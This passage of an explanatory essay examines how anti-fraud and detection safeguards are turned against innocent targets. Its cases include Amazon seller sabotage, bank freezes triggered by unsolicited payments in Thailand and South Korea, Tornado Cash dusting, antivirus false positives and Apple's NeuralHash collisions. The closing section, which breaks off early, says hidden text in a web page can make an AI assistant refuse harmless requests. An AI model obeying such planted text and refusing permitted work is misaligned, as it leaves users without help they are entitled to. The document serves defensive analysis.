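In an investigation for The Verge, excerpted by Longreads (2019), Josh Dzieza described Amazon sellers who turned the company's safeguards against one another. Zac Plansky, who sold weapons accessories, noticed suspicious five-star reviews of one of his rifle scopes and reported them as fake. Two weeks later, according to Newser's *Forget the Police, Amazon Court Is the One to Fear*, Amazon accused him of manipulating reviews and removed his listings.

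Plansky's early report is better evidence of his innocence than a later denial would have been, because a seller who had paid for the reviews would lose what he had bought by reporting them. It isn't conclusive, since a cheat might report a few clumsy reviews as cover. Cynthia Stine, a consultant he hired for $2,500 to help with his appeal, had seen the trick before. In another excerpt, published by The Big Picture (2018), she explains that reviews bought for a competitor work better the more fraudulent they look, as the model above would predict. But Stine earns her living from suspended sellers and mostly hears their side.

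Dzieza also described false safety complaints. After hoverboards began exploding in 2016, Amazon gave more attention to claims that products were dangerous. Some sellers then bought competitors' products, set them on fire and posted photographs in the reviews. Such a photograph is real evidence of a fire, but it doesn't show how it started. Other sellers filed false trademark complaints, much like the false copyright notices sent to Google.

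Longreads reports that Amazon often reinstates sellers only after they admit guilt. An innocent seller who needs the income then has good reason to confess. If Amazon counts such confessions as confirmed violations, its records will overstate its detector's accuracy, and the company will have less reason to fix the detector.

Amazon also filters reviews before publication. Amazon (2024) says it blocked more than 250 million suspected fake reviews in 2023, and Sternfeld (2026), in *Review Manipulation in the Crosshairs*, puts the number for 2024 at over 275 million. Neither figure shows who ordered the reviews. A saboteur gains from blocked reviews only if Amazon also punishes the seller. Sternfeld, whose law firm handles such cases, says Amazon now permanently suspends legitimate sellers over single mistakes. If he is right, a saboteur has more to gain than before.

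A more recent dispute shows how hard these claims are to settle. PPC Land's *Amazon blocks UK seller's whole account 3 days after reinstating the listing* describes a seller who thought the continuing suspension showed that a rival's sabotage had worked. Amazon suggested that the seller might instead need a brand's written permission, which invoices can't prove. The public record doesn't show who was right.

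Even rare sabotage would produce many victims on a marketplace as large as Amazon. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Patent Pseudo-Court Can Halt Sellers With Scant Oversight* reports that about 2 million businesses sold through Amazon in 2025. If sabotage got one in 10,000 of them suspended each year, 200 businesses a year would be affected.

### The Amazon bribery case

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six indicted in connection with multi-million dollar scheme to bribe Amazon employees* (2020) announced charges against six people, most of them consultants to Amazon sellers. The indictment alleged that they paid over $100,000 in bribes to at least ten Amazon employees and contractors, and that they and their clients gained more than $100 million in competitive benefits, much of it from getting suspended products and accounts reinstated. Prosecutors also alleged that bribed insiders suspended competitors'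 accounts and leaked information about Amazon's algorithms, which helped the consultants flood competitors' listings with fake negative reviews.

The IRS's *Final two U.S. based defendants in Amazon bribery case sentenced* (2023) reports that five defendants admitted crimes and were sentenced. The sixth, Nishad Kunju, a former Amazon worker in India, was still a fugitive in September 2023.

| Defendant | Date of sentence | Main penalties |
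|---|---|---|
| Rohit Kadimisetty | February 2022 | 10 months in prison; $50,000 fine |
| Hadis Nuhanovic | February 2023 | 20 months in prison; $100,000 forfeited |
| Ephraim Rosenberg | July 2023 | 2 years' probation, with a year of home confinement; $100,000 fine |
| Joseph Nilsen | September 2023 | 18 months in prison; $20,000 fine |
| Kristen Leccese | September 2023 | 2 years' probation, with 6 months of home confinement; $4,000 fine |

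These convictions don't prove every attack alleged in the indictment, because the defendants pleaded guilty to conspiracies and, in two cases, tax offences. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon seller and consultant sentenced to 20 months in prison* gives the most specific example. Citing court records, prosecutors said Amazon suspended a competitor because of a false intellectual property complaint from Nuhanovic and his associates. They also said Nilsen and Leccese manipulated reviews of competing products. Someone in the scheme also posted cartoonish obscene gestures on competitors' order pages.

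Prosecutors found no evidence that Rosenberg attacked other sellers. In the IRS's *Brooklyn, NY, consultant for Amazon sellers sentenced to home detention and fine* (2023), they said that defendants who did so had faced heavier prison sentences. Leccese's sentence two months later doesn't fit that pattern, since she avoided prison and got a shorter home confinement than Rosenberg. Nilsen's and Nuhanovic's tax offences also make it hard to tell how much the attacks added to their sentences.

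A bribed employee can suspend a competitor without fooling an automated system, and better fraud detection wouldn't prevent it. Leaked information did help people attack the system, because insiders could sell rules that outsiders would otherwise have to learn by probing. Rosenberg also bought internal notes explaining why Amazon had suspended his clients, and used them to write appeals. Explaining suspensions to every seller would reduce the demand for such leaks, but dishonest sellers would also learn what to hide next time.

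### China's new law against fake orders

China's State Administration for Market Regulation listed "reverse brushing" among the newer and better hidden forms of unfair competition in its explanation of new rules for online competition, *关于《网络反不正当竞争暂行规定》的解读* (2024). Reverse brushing means placing fake orders with a rival, as Dong did, whereas ordinary brushing uses fake orders to promote a shop. A revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law took effect on 15 October 2025, according to China Justice Observer. The law firm Marks & Clerk explains that the law forbids businesses to abuse platform rules by directing fake transactions, fake reviews or malicious returns at other businesses, or by getting someone else to do so. Managing IP's *China's amended Anti-Unfair Competition Law* reports that the maximum fine for unfair competition online has risen from 3 million to 5 million yuan.

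The Nanjing court had already jailed Dong without this law, but a specific ban should make ordinary cases easier to bring. It also restores some of the deterrence lost when a platform ignores fake activity, and it penalizes the person who arranged the orders. A victim still has to identify that person, though, and usually only the platform has the payment and account records that could help. Releasing them means admitting that it may have punished the wrong seller.

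## Tainted payments and frozen accounts

A single small payment can be enough to get a bank account frozen, and most account holders can't refuse incoming payments. The sender only needs an account number, which many shops display so that strangers can pay them. Faking enough ad clicks or orders to get someone punished takes more effort; Dong's student, for example, had to buy 1,500 items.

### How screening follows money

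Banks score transactions and look for ones that don't fit an account's history. In The Phuket News' *More bank accounts may be frozen* (2025), Trairong Phiwpan, head of Thailand's cybercrime police, said Thai banks automatically freeze accounts that suddenly receive large sums from unusual sources. Banks also trace money forward from a known bad source, such as an account a fraud victim has reported, and flag or freeze the accounts it reaches.

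Cryptocurrency is easier to trace because anyone can read the public record of transactions. TRM Labs, which sells screening data, can tell a customer whether an address is on a sanctions list, whether it has dealt directly with a listed address, or whether money has passed between the two through other addresses. Each customer chooses which of these to check for, how much money must have moved to count, and whom to block.

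Tracing becomes ambiguous once stolen and legitimate money share an account, because nothing distinguishes one unit from another. *Probing the Mystery of Cryptocurrency Theft* (2019) compares three rules for deciding how tainted the payments out of such an account are. Under "poison", every outgoing payment is fully tainted. Under "haircut", each payment carries the same share of taint as the account. Under "first in, first out", money leaves in the order it arrived.

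*Tendrils of Crime* (2019) gives the example of a wallet with three stolen bitcoins and seven new ones. Its payments count as 100 percent stolen under the poison rule and 30 percent stolen under the haircut rule. The researchers applied both rules to a couple of major thefts from 2014 and found that the taint had reached more than 90 percent of active wallets by 2017. A service that refused any trace of taint would have had few customers left.

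### Ten bad units in an account of 10,000

If an account holds 10,000 in legitimate money and receives 10 from a fraud, the bank could freeze the whole account, freeze only the 10, or treat about 0.1 percent of every later payment from the account as tainted.

| Rule | What the holder loses | What an attacker can do | What a launderer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the whole account | The use of 10,010 until the freeze ends | Block 1,000 of honest money for every 1 sent | Very little with this account after the freeze |
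| Freeze only the 10 | At most 10 | Demand very little, since the holder can still use the rest | Withdraw any money from victims who haven't complained yet |
| Taint 0.1% of later payments | About 1 on each payment of 1,000, if banks withhold the tainted part | Spread traces of taint to everyone the holder pays | Dilute stolen money until nobody objects to it |

Freezing the whole account is harsh, but if the holder is a launderer, the other 10,000 may belong to victims who haven't noticed the fraud yet, and he could move it within minutes. The bank can't immediately tell a launderer from an innocent holder, so a full freeze for a few hours can make sense. A freeze of several weeks gives an extortionist much more leverage, because the holder may need the money for rent or wages.

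If the bank freezes only the 10, an account holder who never expected the money loses nothing. But a shop that has already handed over goods for it loses 10, and the fraudster keeps the goods. If the holder has already spent the 10, the bank has to either freeze 10 of the holder's legitimate money or follow the payment to the next account.

Under the third rule, the tainted share is exactly 10/10,010, or about 0.0999 percent. A payment of 1,000 therefore includes about 1 of tainted money. If the recipient already had 9,000, the tainted share of the new balance is about 0.01 percent. The total taint stays at 10, but it spreads to more people with every payment.

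The effect on those people depends on how large a tainted share services accept. If services refuse money with any taint, this rule is as harsh as a full freeze and also affects everyone the holder pays. If they ignore tainted shares below 1 percent, an attacker has to send about 101 instead of 10 to get this account blocked. But a launderer could then get 10,000 in stolen money accepted by mixing it with a little over 990,000 in honest money.

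A first-in, first-out rule would keep the taint from spreading. If 10 tainted units entered an account that already held 10,000 clean ones, the holder could spend the 10,000 cleanly, and the next 10 to leave would carry all the taint. However, a launderer who knows the rule can work out which payment will be tainted and send it to an unsuspecting shop.

### The Tornado Cash transfers

On 8 August 2022, the U.S. Treasury (2022) imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a mixer that pools cryptocurrency deposits to hide who pays whom. North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. The sanctions covered 45 addresses on Ethereum, a network whose currency is ether, and prohibited Americans from dealing with them.

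Anyone could still deposit ether in Tornado Cash and have it sent to any address without the recipient's agreement. *Someone Is Trolling Celebs by Sending ETH From Tornado Cash* (Tan, Knight and De, 2022) reports that the next day an anonymous user sent small amounts to celebrities and prominent people in the industry, a practice known as dusting. The Block's *Crypto notables are being sent ETH from sanctioned Tornado Cash wallets* lists the talk show host Jimmy Fallon and Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the exchange Coinbase, among the recipients.

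Blockworks' *DeFi Web Apps Block Users Hit by Tornado Cash ‘Dust Attack’*, citing the analytics firm PeckShield, reports that more than 600 addresses received the payments. Both that article and LexBlog's *OFAC Sanctions Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) give the amount as 0.01 ether each, worth $19.25. The Block reported 0.1 ether, which would have been worth about $190 at the same price.

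That weekend Justin Sun, founder of the cryptocurrency network Tron, said the website of the lending service Aave had blocked him after one of these transfers. Anthony Sassano, a well-known Ethereum advocate, reported the same. Two other services, Uniswap and Balancer, reportedly blocked users. TRM Labs wrote that "many users" had lost access to platforms but gave no number. Most of the 600 recipients may never have noticed a problem.

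Aave used TRM Labs' data, which identified every wallet that had dealt with Tornado Cash since the sanctions, including dusted ones. Aave later said the data was correct and its own website had caused the errors. The Block's *Aave says on-chain wallet address censorship would require DAO consensus* reports that the company had configured the connection to TRM Labs wrongly. Sun's wallet had received money from a sanctioned service, but Aave's website treated this as something he had done. TRM Labs explains that blocking anyone who had dealt with a sanctioned address hadn't caused problems before, because such dealings were nearly always intentional.

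The blocks did limited damage because they affected only the websites, and people could still reach the underlying lending and trading programs by other routes. Aave corrected its settings, and Sassano said it had lifted his block. The sender was apparently protesting against the sanctions and chose the recipients deliberately, but may not have expected or wanted anyone to block them.

TRM Labs changed its service so that dealings with Tornado Cash from before the sanctions no longer counted against an address. This was fair to earlier users but didn't help dusted wallets, which had received the money after the sanctions. Customers could also set a minimum amount to exclude dust, but an attacker could get past it by sending more. TRM Labs was working on ways to estimate whether a transfer was unsolicited, but said it couldn't dismiss suspected dusting without clear guidance from regulators.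 Its customers could face civil penalties for violations they didn't know about, so they had good reason to block too many people rather than too few.

The Treasury's guidance only partly resolved this. Ropes & Gray's *OFAC Issues FAQs to Clarify Tornado Cash Sanctions* explains that the prohibitions technically applied even to unsolicited transfers, and that recipients had to report them. The Treasury said it would not prioritise enforcement in such cases, according to FindKnowDo's *OFAC Issued Guidance on Virtual Currency Mixer Sanctions*. The wording reproduced in No BS Bitcoin's *US Treasury OFAC Releases Clarifications on Tornado Cash Sanctions* limits this to transfers whose only link to sanctions is Tornado Cash. A promise not to prioritise enforcement gives cautious companies less assurance than permission would.

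In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled against the Treasury in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The commentary *OFAC FAQ 1078* then predicted that the Treasury would withdraw or amend its guidance on dusting. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025.

### Thailand's mass freezes

In September 2025, Thai shop owners, street vendors and workers found that banks had frozen their accounts without warning, according to Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025). A decree issued that year required banks to suspend transactions connected to mule accounts, which fraudsters use to move stolen money under other people's names. To recover victims' money, the authorities traced it from the mule accounts to the accounts of people who had received it as payment.

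Officials insisted these were not full freezes. In The Star's *Thailand's Digital Economy and Society Ministry explains money trail suspension* (2025), the ministry says banks held only the suspect amount and left the rest of the balance usable. Freezing a whole account required a formal police order. The Nation's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025) reports that a suspension could last at most seven days.

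The ministry and the vendors could both have been right. The Phuket News reported that Thailand's central bank had found the amount to be frozen was sometimes larger than the balance, so the account showed a negative figure. If a vendor receives a suspect payment of 5,000 baht and has only 3,000 left after buying stock, a hold on just the 5,000 blocks her whole balance.

Banks suspended about 10,000 accounts between 7 and 11 September. Nobody has established how many holders were innocent. On 14 September, officials reviewed just over 100 cases and released 11 accounts. The Nation reports that they found most of the others directly linked to the fraudulent money. But in Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing*, central bank official Daranee Saeju attributes the low number of releases to "verification limitations". A direct link doesn't prove guilt, since anyone who sold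 a refrigerator to a fraudster would have one.

Trairong said that fraudsters were increasingly buying goods from unsuspecting vendors and reselling them for cash. This was ordinary laundering, and the buyers gained nothing from the freeze that followed, so the vendors weren't targets in the way Paper Pass was. Trairong also said that some vendors had staged fake sales for a commission, so a bank can't safely release every account whose owner has a receipt.

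The freezes also affected people whose accounts were not frozen. Many shops stopped accepting payments by QR code, according to Chiang Mai Citylife's *Vendors continue using QR Payments despite mule account freeze risks* (2025), but vendors at one Chiang Mai market kept accepting them because they would otherwise lose sales. The Bank of Thailand attributed abnormal cash withdrawals in September 2025 to fear of the freezes, according to Thairath's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026).

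On 15 September, the central bank and the Thai Bankers' Association announced that banks would release cleared customers' accounts within four hours, or one working day at most, instead of three to seven days. Banks would also notify customers by text message or in their banking app, and suspend only accounts directly connected to a fraud case. The central bank was developing a system to release innocent people's accounts even if they hadn't complained. Pattaya Mail reports that small balances and merchants would get priority.

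Thailand has since planned tougher measures. Thairath's *Government Advances Crackdown on Mule Accounts* (2026) describes draft criteria under which banks would suspend all accounts of an identified mule-account owner, at every bank, and freeze high-risk accounts before any victim had complained. The government's deputy spokesperson acknowledged that this could affect innocent people, who could call a hotline. Under the new rules, a vendor wrongly listed as a mule couldn't switch to another bank, as a vendor with a frozen account might have done in 2025.

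### Account blackmail in South Korea

In South Korea, criminals have had other people's bank accounts frozen by exploiting an anti-fraud law. Under the *Special Act on the Prevention of Telecommunications-based Financial Fraud* (2011; Korea Legislation Research Institute translation, including amendments up to May 2023), a bank must immediately suspend payments from an entire account when a victim applies for help and the bank finds grounds for suspicion. A bank that fails to do so must compensate anyone who loses money as a result.

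Bang's *The One Who Flies Above the Runner* describes a gang that worked with phone fraudsters and sent small amounts of the proceeds to the operators of illegal gambling sites. When the fraud victims reported their losses, banks froze the operators' accounts. A deposit of a few thousand won could block hundreds of millions. The gang put a Telegram contact name in the sender field so the operators knew whom to pay.

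The operators paid between 1 million and about 20 million won each to have the freezes lifted. Police counted more than 350 affected sites and more than 800 million won in payments, an average of roughly 2.3 million per site. The operators were convenient to extort because they were not innocent and couldn't go to the police. The fraud reports that triggered the freezes were true, so checking whether the money was stolen wouldn't have exposed the scheme.

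Asia Economy's *Unknown Money in Your Account?* describes a simpler version that doesn't require stolen money. The attacker sends the target his own money, then falsely tells the bank that a fraudster tricked him into sending it. Some attackers demand payment to withdraw the report, while others only want revenge and never contact the target. In one case, a man received a million won from a stranger on a Friday night. Over the next three days, the stranger sent him one won at a time with messages threatening to report him on Monday.

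Official figures don't show how common this is. Asia Economy reports that suspended accounts rose from 27,652 in 2023 to 32,409 in 2024, but that count includes real fraud. *KB Kookmin Bank, Shinhan Bank and Peers See Fraud-Linked Account Freezes* (Lee, 2026) reports that five large banks froze 72,128 accounts between January and May 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier. That count also includes real fraud, and industry officials attributed the increase to new kinds of fraud, such as investment scams.

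Asia Economy's *Relief for Victims of New 'Account Threat' Scam* describes a 2023 South Korean government proposal to let a bank freeze only the disputed amount if it decides that the holder didn't use the account to obtain the proceeds of fraud. This would remove most of the blackmailer's leverage while keeping the money available for a real victim. But the holder may be under pressure to pay until the bank decides.

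In May 2026, the Financial Supervisory Service was still dealing with account holders who had faced restrictions for months. It set banks a deadline of five business days to review an objection, which requests for more documents can extend to thirteen, according to Asia Economy's *Account Frozen by Voice Phishing?*. Banks must promptly release everything except the disputed deposit if the deposit is small, the account has no earlier suspensions and its other transactions are clearly living expenses. That should help an employee who uses the account to receive a salary and pay rent. Market vendors are the easiest people to send money to, but they might not qualify because they take payments from strangers all day.

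## Harmless files made to match a blacklist: antivirus and image scanning

Antivirus programs and image scanners compare a file with a list of known bad files, often with little information about where it came from. An attacker can therefore turn them against a harmless file by making it resemble an entry on the list. The gang that blackmailed gambling sites in South Korea, by contrast, needed real stolen money, because the banks reacted to where a payment had come from.

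### Three ways to match a file

The strictest way to match files against a blacklist is to compare cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from every byte of a file. Changing a single byte produces a completely different hash, so a harmless file will practically never match a given piece of malware. But malware authors can escape detection by changing any one byte.

Antivirus companies therefore also look for byte patterns, which are sequences of bytes taken from known malware, sometimes with gaps between them. Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues (2017) use "signature" for both hashes and byte patterns in *Automatically Inferring Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks*. A good byte pattern captures something the malware needs in order to work, such as the instructions that decrypt its hidden code. Many of the patterns Wressnegger and colleagues found instead matched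 incidental material, such as compressed data or a piece of text.

Image scanners use perceptual hashes, short codes computed so that similar images get similar codes. Resizing a photo changes most of its bytes but should barely affect its perceptual hash. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, Facebook's PDQ and Apple's NeuralHash all work this way.

Struppek and colleagues, in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021), describe NeuralHash as a two-step process. A neural network first turns an image *x* into a vector *e*(*x*), a list of numbers that represents its visual features. The second step divides the space of possible vectors with 96 planes and records which side of each plane the vector is on. If *w*ᵢ is the direction perpendicular to the *i*th plane, then

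bit *i* = 1 if *w*ᵢ · *e*(*x*) ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

A random plane separates two vectors at an angle of θ degrees with probability θ/180, so all 96 bits agree with probability (1 − θ/180)⁹⁶. This is about 77 percent for two copies of a photo whose vectors differ by half a degree, and about 10⁻²⁹ for two unrelated images whose vectors are at right angles. Unrelated real photos match far more often than that because their vectors aren't spread out so evenly.

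| Method | What counts as a match | How a bad file escapes | How a harmless file can match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic hash | Every byte is the same | Change any byte | Somebody lists the harmless file itself |
| Byte pattern | The file contains certain bytes | Change those bytes | It contains them by chance, or somebody put them there |
| Perceptual hash | The codes are equal or close | Alter the image until the codes differ enough | The codes agree by chance, or somebody altered the image |

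Looser matching catches more disguised copies of blacklisted files but also flags more harmless files. An attacker can exploit this by altering a harmless file until it matches an entry on the blacklist, or by getting an entry added that matches harmless files people already have.

### The allegation against Kaspersky

In August 2015, Reuters reported that two former employees of Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow antivirus company, had accused it of secretly making rivals' products flag harmless files. In the report, which iTnews carried as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, they said the campaign had run on and off for more than ten years and peaked between 2009 and 2013. Its alleged targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast. They also said the company's co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller rivals he thought were copying his software.

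The alleged method exploited how antivirus companies share information through Google's VirusTotal, which collects suspicious files and passes them on to the companies. The former employees said Kaspersky's engineers would insert malicious code into a common program file and submit it there anonymously. Rivals would then flag the doctored file, and if it looked enough like the original, their products would flag the original on customers' computers too.

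Dennis Batchelder, who directed Microsoft's antimalware research, recalled that in March 2013 its antivirus program quarantined harmless printer code because it resembled a doctored file. His team eventually found thousands of good files that somebody had altered to look malicious. AVG's former chief technology officer, Yuval Ben-Itzhak, described waves of bad samples about four times a year for roughly four years, ending in early 2013.

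Nobody has publicly identified the culprit. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident, and Avast's chief operating officer had suspected malware writers who wanted some fun. Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied ever running such a campaign and said an unknown source had caused it similar trouble in 2012.

Two weeks later, Reuters described emails that Eugene Kaspersky had supposedly written in 2009. In the emails, according to the version of the report in The Moscow Times, *Russia's Kaspersky Threatened to 'Rub Out' Rival, E-mail Shows*, he talks of hitting AVG with false positives and says a similar trick had worked against a Chinese competitor in 2002 and 2003. Kaspersky Lab (2015) said in a second statement that the emails "may not be legitimate". If they are genuine, they are stronger evidence than the former employees' memories, because he wrote them years before the accusation.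 They would show that he wanted to attack AVG, but not that anyone did. The dates fit the start of AVG's troubles, though they would also fit a campaign by somebody else.

Kaspersky openly ran a smaller test in 2010. It told VirusTotal that ten harmless files were malicious, and within a week and a half as many as 14 other companies had flagged them. Kaspersky's statement mentions 20 files, which would match Reuters' figure of ten if the company had labelled only half of them malicious. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) reports a similar experiment by a Russian competitor, Dr.Web, which sent a testing laboratory two clean files with small modifications. Seven products flagged them immediately. A week later half of the products did, although Dr.Web says it had never flagged the files and had told the laboratory they were harmless.

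Copying makes agreement between products much less informative. Suppose each product wrongly flags one harmless file in 1,000. If three products judge independently, all three will flag about one harmless file in a billion. If two of them copy the third, all three will flag one in 1,000, and the user still sees three verdicts. The company that complained about Bourdon's Tor relay relied on VirusTotal's collected verdicts, which can have this problem.

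Companies have good reasons to copy, because new malware appears faster than any one of them can analyse it and rechecking everything would delay protection. But they can test a new signature on a large collection of clean files before releasing it. iTnews reported that the industry became less willing to trust competitors' verdicts and spent more on removing false positives, and that security executives said the problem had shrunk. Ben-Itzhak said the bad samples stopped after AVG improved its detection and added special filters.

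### Allergy attacks

Some systems generate their own signatures, as Autograph did for computer worms. In *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, Chung and Mok (2006) use the term "allergy attack" for tricking such a system into blocking normal traffic.

The researchers tested the attack on Autograph with two attacking machines, trying to block requests for three web pages. To make the attack harder, they first added pieces of those requests to the list of material Autograph wasn't supposed to use in signatures. In every setting where the attack could work at all, at least eight of ten attempts still produced a usable signature. But they fed Autograph recorded attack traffic without the background noise of a real network. The signatures were also often cruder than intended, and many would have blocked every web request from Internet Explorer.

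Testing each new signature against a collection of normal traffic won't stop an attacker who targets traffic that doesn't exist yet. Many news sites include the date in their page addresses. A signature containing tomorrow's date would match nothing in today's collection, so it would pass the test and block the site's new articles the next day. In a follow-up paper, Chung and Mok (2007) described two more advanced attacks that this defence can't stop.

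They blamed the weakness on programs that extract common bytes from suspicious traffic without analyzing what those bytes do. A date in a web address contributes nothing to a worm's attack, so a program that analyzed how the attack works would leave it out. That takes much more work than extracting common bytes, and the programs exist because worms spread too fast for people to analyze carefully.

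### Signatures planted in harmless data

Wressnegger and colleagues altered harmless files rather than the blacklist. They tested ClamAV, a free scanner whose signatures are public, and four commercial products they didn't name. To work out the signatures, they changed parts of 9,969 malware files and observed which changes stopped a product from detecting them. This probing requires no access to the product's code. On average, 38 percent of the signatures they studied were byte patterns, 54 percent were hashes, and they couldn't work out the remaining 8 percent.

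The researchers then inserted the byte patterns into harmless programs, and 68 percent of the patterns still triggered detection. The share ranged from 23 percent for one product to 95 percent for ClamAV, which accounted for nearly half of the successes. For the four commercial products combined, it was about 55 percent. If the hashes and unknown signatures are counted as failures, an attacker could have planted roughly a quarter of all the signatures in the study.

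An attacker can plant a signature without being able to edit files on the victim's computer, because ordinary programs store text from strangers. A server's log records usernames from failed logins, an email program may keep all messages in one file, and a browser's cookie database contains names chosen by websites. Wressnegger and colleagues planted signatures through each of these routes. They showed that a scanner could remove the login log, which would hide an attempt to guess passwords, and that a single email could make a scanner remove a user's whole mailbox. Another scanner blocked access to the cookies, forcing the user to log in to websites again. The results depend on the settings, since a scanner that only displays a warning wouldn't remove anything.

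Something similar had already happened outside the laboratory in 2014, when the signature of an old virus appeared in the Bitcoin blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many users keep on their computers. Microsoft Security Essentials mistook the blockchain file for malware and removed it. Wressnegger and colleagues couldn't determine whether the signature was a demonstration or part of an attack.

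Using a second company's scanner to check incoming email usually wouldn't help. Only about 5 percent of the signatures fully overlapped with another company's, so the scanner checking incoming email would normally pass the planted text and the other scanner would then react to it. Other remedies are fairly simple. Antivirus companies can limit a signature to the kind of file it came from, so that a pattern from a malicious web script can't get a mailbox flagged. Email programs can store each message separately, so that the scanner deletes only the attacker's email. Checking that a pattern is part of working malicious code would be more thorough, but Wressnegger and colleagues call this challenging.

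### Apple's photo scanner

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. Other companies usually scan images on their own servers. Apple wanted to find the illegal images without seeing users' other photos, so it planned to compute each photo's NeuralHash on the phone and compare it with an encrypted list of known hashes.

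Apple would have learned nothing from a single match. Its servers could have decrypted small, low-resolution copies of the matching photos only after about 30 matches in one account. Apple would then have checked those copies with a second, secret perceptual hash, and a human reviewer would have looked at them. If the reviewer confirmed the matches, Apple would have closed the account and reported the owner to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC).

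The threshold of 30 gives excellent protection against accidents. Suppose an accidental match occurs in one of every million photos, and someone has 10,000 photos. The expected number of accidental matches is 10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.01, so roughly one such library in 100 would contain at least one. If Apple had acted on a single match, a billion users with libraries of this size would have produced about 10 million false alarms. For a library of *n* photos with a false-match probability of *p*, the chance of at least 30 accidental matches is approximately

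P(*X* ≥ 30) ≈ e^(−*np*) (*np*)³⁰ / 30!

With *np* = 0.01, this comes to about 4 × 10⁻⁹³. Apple promised only that the chance of wrongly flagging an account would be below one in a trillion per year. Under these assumptions, a library would need nearly six million photos for the chance to reach one in a trillion.

The calculation assumes that accidental matches are independent, but people often take many nearly identical photos. In an extreme case, the 10,000 photos might all be in bursts of 30, where if one photo in a burst matches, they all do. Each of the roughly 333 bursts would have a one-in-a-million chance of matching, so the probability of a false alarm would be about one in 3,000. Real libraries are somewhere in between. The hash is equally accurate in both examples, so the tiny probability in the first comes from assuming independence.

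An attacker with a copy of NeuralHash can deliberately produce matches by testing each altered image before sending it and discarding the failures. If half of the attempts work, about 60 attempts will yield 30 matching images. Raising the threshold from 29 to 30 makes an accidental false alarm about 3,000 times less likely, but the attacker needs only one more matching image.

### False matches made on purpose

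In August 2021, a developer extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's existing software, and other people quickly published unrelated images that shared a hash. Apple replied that this was a generic version, not the final one, and that its secret second hash would catch these false matches. Struppek and colleagues then found that slight changes to an image could force a false match or prevent a true one. They concluded that perceptual hashes based on neural networks weren't ready for scanning on people's own devices.

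Older hashes that don't use neural networks, such as PhotoDNA and PDQ, have the same weakness. In *Squint Hard Enough*, Prokos, Fendley and colleagues (2023) altered ordinary images to match a hash chosen in advance, and did so for both systems. They judged existing perceptual hashes "likely insufficiently robust" for use in encrypted services.

Levy and Robinson (2022) support this kind of scanning, but in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* they call it "relatively simple" to create a harmless image that a scanner identifies as possible abuse. Both held senior technical posts in British intelligence and cybersecurity, though they weren't stating government policy. They also credit PhotoDNA with an excellent false positive rate. That doesn't contradict Prokos and colleagues, because the rate describes photos that nobody has altered to deceive it.

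An attacker would still have faced two obstacles. First, to produce a match, they needed a hash on Apple's list, which Apple had encrypted. They could compute one from a known abuse image, but possessing such an image is a serious crime. Second, they had to get the altered images into the target's photo library, though some messaging apps can save incoming pictures there automatically. Neither obstacle would stop someone who already traded in abuse images and wanted to frame an enemy.

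### What the remaining checks assume

If the attacker can produce 30 matches at will, only the second hash and the reviewer protect the innocent owner. Suppose a share *s* of forged images also matched under the second hash, and Apple still required 30 matches at that stage. The attacker would then need about 30/*s* images. That would be 30 million if forged images matched as rarely as other harmless photos and that rate were one in a million, but only 300 if a tenth of them matched.

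The second hash therefore has to make different mistakes from the first, and the attacker mustn't be able to copy it. NeuralHash had to run on phones, where anyone could eventually extract it. A hash on Apple's servers is easier to keep secret, and the attacker couldn't learn from its results without seeing them. But an employee could leak it, as Amazon's insiders allegedly leaked information about its algorithms. If Apple had used PhotoDNA or PDQ, attackers could have started from methods that researchers had already demonstrated. Once attackers know both functions, they can try to make images that match under both, and *s* may approach 1.

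Human review doesn't depend on secrecy, because a reviewer shown a forged image made from a photo of a cat will see a cat and dismiss the match. But reviewers need time to look properly, and the low-resolution copies must show enough detail. An attacker could make their job harder by starting with legal pornography featuring young-looking adults. A reviewer who knew that two programs had already matched 30 such images might distrust their own doubts. Apple would also have had more to fear from ignoring real abuse than from reporting an innocent customer, so reviewers might have reported doubtful cases.

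Levy and Robinson argue that the "multiple independent checks" before any referral to police reduce the danger of framing. In 2021, Britain's National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports from NCMEC and referred 20,038 to local police forces. Some reports were incomplete and others turned out not to concern child abuse, so these figures don't measure how reliably the checks would catch a forgery. The checks also have to be independent in practice. If each reviewer assumes the previous one looked carefully, three approvals may be little more reliable than one, as with the antivirus companies that copied each other. Even if the police never get involved, someone whose account is closed can lose years of photos and email.

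Someone with influence over the list could add the hash of a harmless picture, such as a political cartoon, without forging any images. The scanner would then correctly find everyone who had saved that picture. Checking a second hash wouldn't help if both lists came from the same source. Apple planned to use only hashes supplied by at least two child safety organisations under different governments, which assumes that the organisations don't copy each other's entries. Levy and Robinson suggest a consistent international list, with cryptographic guarantees and private audits to show that it contains only abuse images.

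Apple postponed its plan in September 2021 after widespread criticism and abandoned it in December 2022, so no real attacker ever tested its checks. It later cited the risks of surveillance and data theft as its reasons. Levy and Robinson still think scanning on people's devices can be safe in many situations, depending on what the scanner is for. For example, when an offender sends abuse images to a child to gain the child's trust, the scanner on the child's phone has to recognise the real images. The offender would gain nothing by sending a harmless picture that sets it off.

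## AI safeguards used to deny service

A stranger's email can make an antivirus scanner remove a whole mailbox. Similarly, text in a web page or document can make an AI assistant refuse a harmless request, even if the user has never seen that text.

### Two layers of refusal

Chatbots and agents run on large language models, programs that generate text. Agents also take actions, such as clicking buttons or running code. Developers train these models to decline certain requests, such as for help building a bomb.

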